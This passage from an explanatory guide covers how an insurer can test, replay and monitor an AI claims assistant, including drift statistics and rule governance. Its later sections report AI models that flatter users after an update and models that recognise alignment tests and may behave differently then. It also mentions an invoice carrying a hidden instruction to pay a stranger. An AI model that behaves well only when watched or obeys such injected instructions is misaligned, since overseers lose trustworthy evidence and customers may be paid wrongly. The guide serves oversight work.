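The insurer could use the same method for its ban on health details. A model would propose situations, such as a builder needing to know why nobody can move the furniture, and then invent matching claim files. An employee who didn't write the rule should decide what each letter should contain.

The insurer should avoid the shortcut suggested by Mavračić's Policy Cards, in which a test program reads the same card as the live system and checks whether the system obeys it. This detects a gateway that ignores the card. But if the card contains the wrong limit, the program will test for that limit, and a system that obeys it will pass.

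### Replaying the tests after a change

The insurer should run its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a rule, because even a small update can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published specification. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback during training.

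Ahmed and colleagues cite audits which found that providers may serve a compressed version of a model without disclosing it. The compressed model is cheaper to run but may answer differently. An insurer that runs its own model can compare fingerprints of the model file. An insurer that rents a model can't inspect the file, so it should also replay its tests on a schedule, perhaps every week.

When a rule changes, the insurer can replay old payment requests through both versions. If managers are considering a £300 limit, the comparison will list every past payout that would newly need sign-off, so they can work out how many more approvers they would need.

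Changing the model calls for a different kind of replay, because the new model may write different letters and request different payouts. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. Researchers count unwanted behaviour in the new answers to forecast how often it will occur after release, then check the forecast against live traffic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations.

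For GPT-5.4, the researchers looked at types of unwanted behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent after release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts help reveal what can go wrong, but ordinary cases give a much better estimate of how often it will.

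To do the same, the insurer would replay last month's claims through the new assistant with the payment system disconnected. Each replay is realistic for only one step. Joan Pratt's recorded reply may not answer a question from the new assistant about when she first noticed the damp, so the tester would have to stop there or invent a reply. The recordings also contain personal data, so the insurer should protect them as carefully as the original claims.

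### Checking live records

Tests cover the cases that somebody thought of or recorded. The insurer also has to check what the live system does, and for payments it can check every one. For each payout, software can look up the total on the claim and confirm that the required sign-off exists. The check should start from the bank's list of payments, because a payout that bypassed the gateway won't appear in the gateway's log.

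The log needs enough detail for an engineer to trace a payout or a letter back to the registry. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and D, 2026) describes a design that labels every answer with the model version, the prompt template, the documents retrieved, the results of one of its checks and the time of each step. The insurer should add the version of each rule that the gateway applied. Then, if violations begin on a Tuesday, an engineer can find out what changed that day.

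The insurer must also keep the log long enough to use it in a dispute. The bank's Policy Card sets a retention period of 90 days, but the tribunal in Moffatt's case ruled 15 months after the chatbot conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A company that had deleted its log after 90 days would have had no record of its own to compare with the screenshot.

Letters take longer to check than payments, because a person or a judging model has to read them. The insurer can read a random sample, but it may need a large one if violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found requests that broke the company's election policies in about 0.002% of them, or roughly five. A random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained none.

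### Telling drift from chance

Suppose employees read 3,000 letters to third parties and find no health details in any of them. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and violations are independent, the chance of finding none in 3,000 letters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The insurer can find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

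The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If it sends 100,000 such letters a year, there could still be up to 100 violations. The calculation also assumes that employees notice every violation they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to 0.125%. Even if they notice every violation, they would have to read 30,000 letters and find none to lower the limit to 0.01%.

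Now suppose the employees had found 6 violations in 3,000 letters before an update to the model, and find 18 in 3,000 letters afterwards. The rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.6%, with an overall rate of 0.4%. A standard test compares the difference with the amount of variation to expect by chance:

z = (0.006 − 0.002) / √(0.004 × 0.996 × (1/3,000 + 1/3,000)) ≈ 2.45

If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014), or about 2% of the time by an exact calculation, which suits small counts better. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A rise from 6 to 10 would be much weaker evidence, because a gap of that size would occur by chance about a third of the time.

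Even if the rise is real, something other than the update may have caused it. If the second sample came from an icy month, more customers would have mentioned broken wrists, giving the assistant more chances to disclose them. The insurer can separate the two explanations by running the same claims through the old and new models.

The calculation also assumes that violations are independent, but they may share a cause. If one faulty template produced 12 of the 18 letters, the insurer has one mistake to fix, and the calculation exaggerates the evidence for a general decline. If the insurer tests 40 unchanged rules every month and investigates any result with *p* below 5%, it should expect about two false alarms a month. It could use a stricter threshold, or repeat the test on new letters before it attributes a result to the update.

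### Finding the fault

Suppose the bank's list includes two payouts on one claim, £480 in the morning and £140 in the afternoon, with no sign-off. Together they total £620, so the second payout seems to have broken the £500 rule. Checking the log can narrow down the reason.

| What the log contains | Likely fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for the second payout | Another tool bypassed the gateway | Remove that tool's access to the money |
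| A decision under version 1 of the rule | An update failed on one server | Install version 2 and check the fingerprint |
| A decision under version 2, with an earlier total of £0 | The payment records were out of date | Decide payouts on the same claim one after another |
| A decision under the burst-pipe exception | None, unless the claim was for something else | Correct the claim type if it was wrong |

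The model was not to blame in any of the four cases. The insurer should add the pair of payments to its permanent tests and record the date, cause and fix in the registry.

When a rule is written in ordinary language, the wording itself may be at fault. One statement in OpenAI's specification tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and acknowledge its lack of expertise. Most models scored badly on it. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The researchers concluded that the statement was badly worded and that the judges had applied it literally, against its purpose.

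The insurer's ban on health details has a similar weakness, because it also blocks a message Joan Pratt has asked the assistant to pass on. The insurer should reword the ban instead of retraining the assistant to ignore her.

### Who may change the rule

The engineer who finds a mismatch shouldn't be the one to decide that the rule was wrong. Under Mavračić's scheme, compliance and governance specialists write the rules and engineers make the system conform to them. Any change to a card creates a new version that needs approval. For the £500 limit, the head of claims could propose the change and the finance director could approve it, much as maker-checker has one person enter a payment and another approve it. The assistant should not be able to edit the registry.

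Without this separation, editing the rule is the easiest way to remove a mismatch. Suppose a faulty update lets the assistant pay up to £750 without sign-off. An employee under pressure to clear the alert raises the registry's limit from £500 to £750, and every test passes again. But nobody has checked how many wrong payouts between £500 and £750 the approvers used to catch. If the next fault lets through £900, the employee can edit the registry again, and it will end up describing whatever the system does.

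Sometimes what employees do is better than the written rule. For example, they may have started to confirm new accounts by video call because it makes impersonation harder. The insurer should then change the rule, but only if the evidence would have justified the change had nobody broken it. The new version should apply from its approval date, and earlier breaches should stay recorded as breaches, because backdating the rule would hide them from an auditor.

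### Why tests may not predict live behaviour

This testing assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as with real customers, but a model may be able to tell the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems.

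The figure doesn't mean that 96% of the test results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it, or behave the same either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. For example, an assistant that approves a forged invoice from "Test Customer" might have refused the same invoice from Joan Pratt.

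A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, and it could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The classifier might have relied on differences in style, so this doesn't prove that the models understood they were in a test, but the information was available to them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware.

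Models are less likely to reason about being tested when the cases are real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often models reasoned about being tested or scored, which the researchers call metagaming. It occurred in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests, but in 0.12% of live traffic. In replayed conversations, the rate was within 2.6 times the live rate. This is another reason for the insurer to replay old claims rather than invent new ones.

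Realistic details can't always keep a model from recognizing a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the surroundings from clues in the task itself. The insurer can remove the first kind by replacing account numbers like 12345678 and giving its invented customers an ordinary claims history. But an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger is suspicious in any setting, and a model may reasonably guess that it is a test.

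Developers with far more resources than an insurer have missed serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that companies still need such tests but should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

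The £500 limit is largely safe from this problem, because the gateway applies it even if the assistant behaves differently when tested. The ban on health details is more vulnerable, since it depends partly on how the assistant writes. The insurer could give a new model 5% of its claims at first and have employees check every letter addressed to a third party before it goes out. If they found 6 violations in 3,000 replayed letters but 18 in 3,000 live ones, the difference would again be unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer should then keep the old model for the other 95% of claims until it knows what the replay missed.
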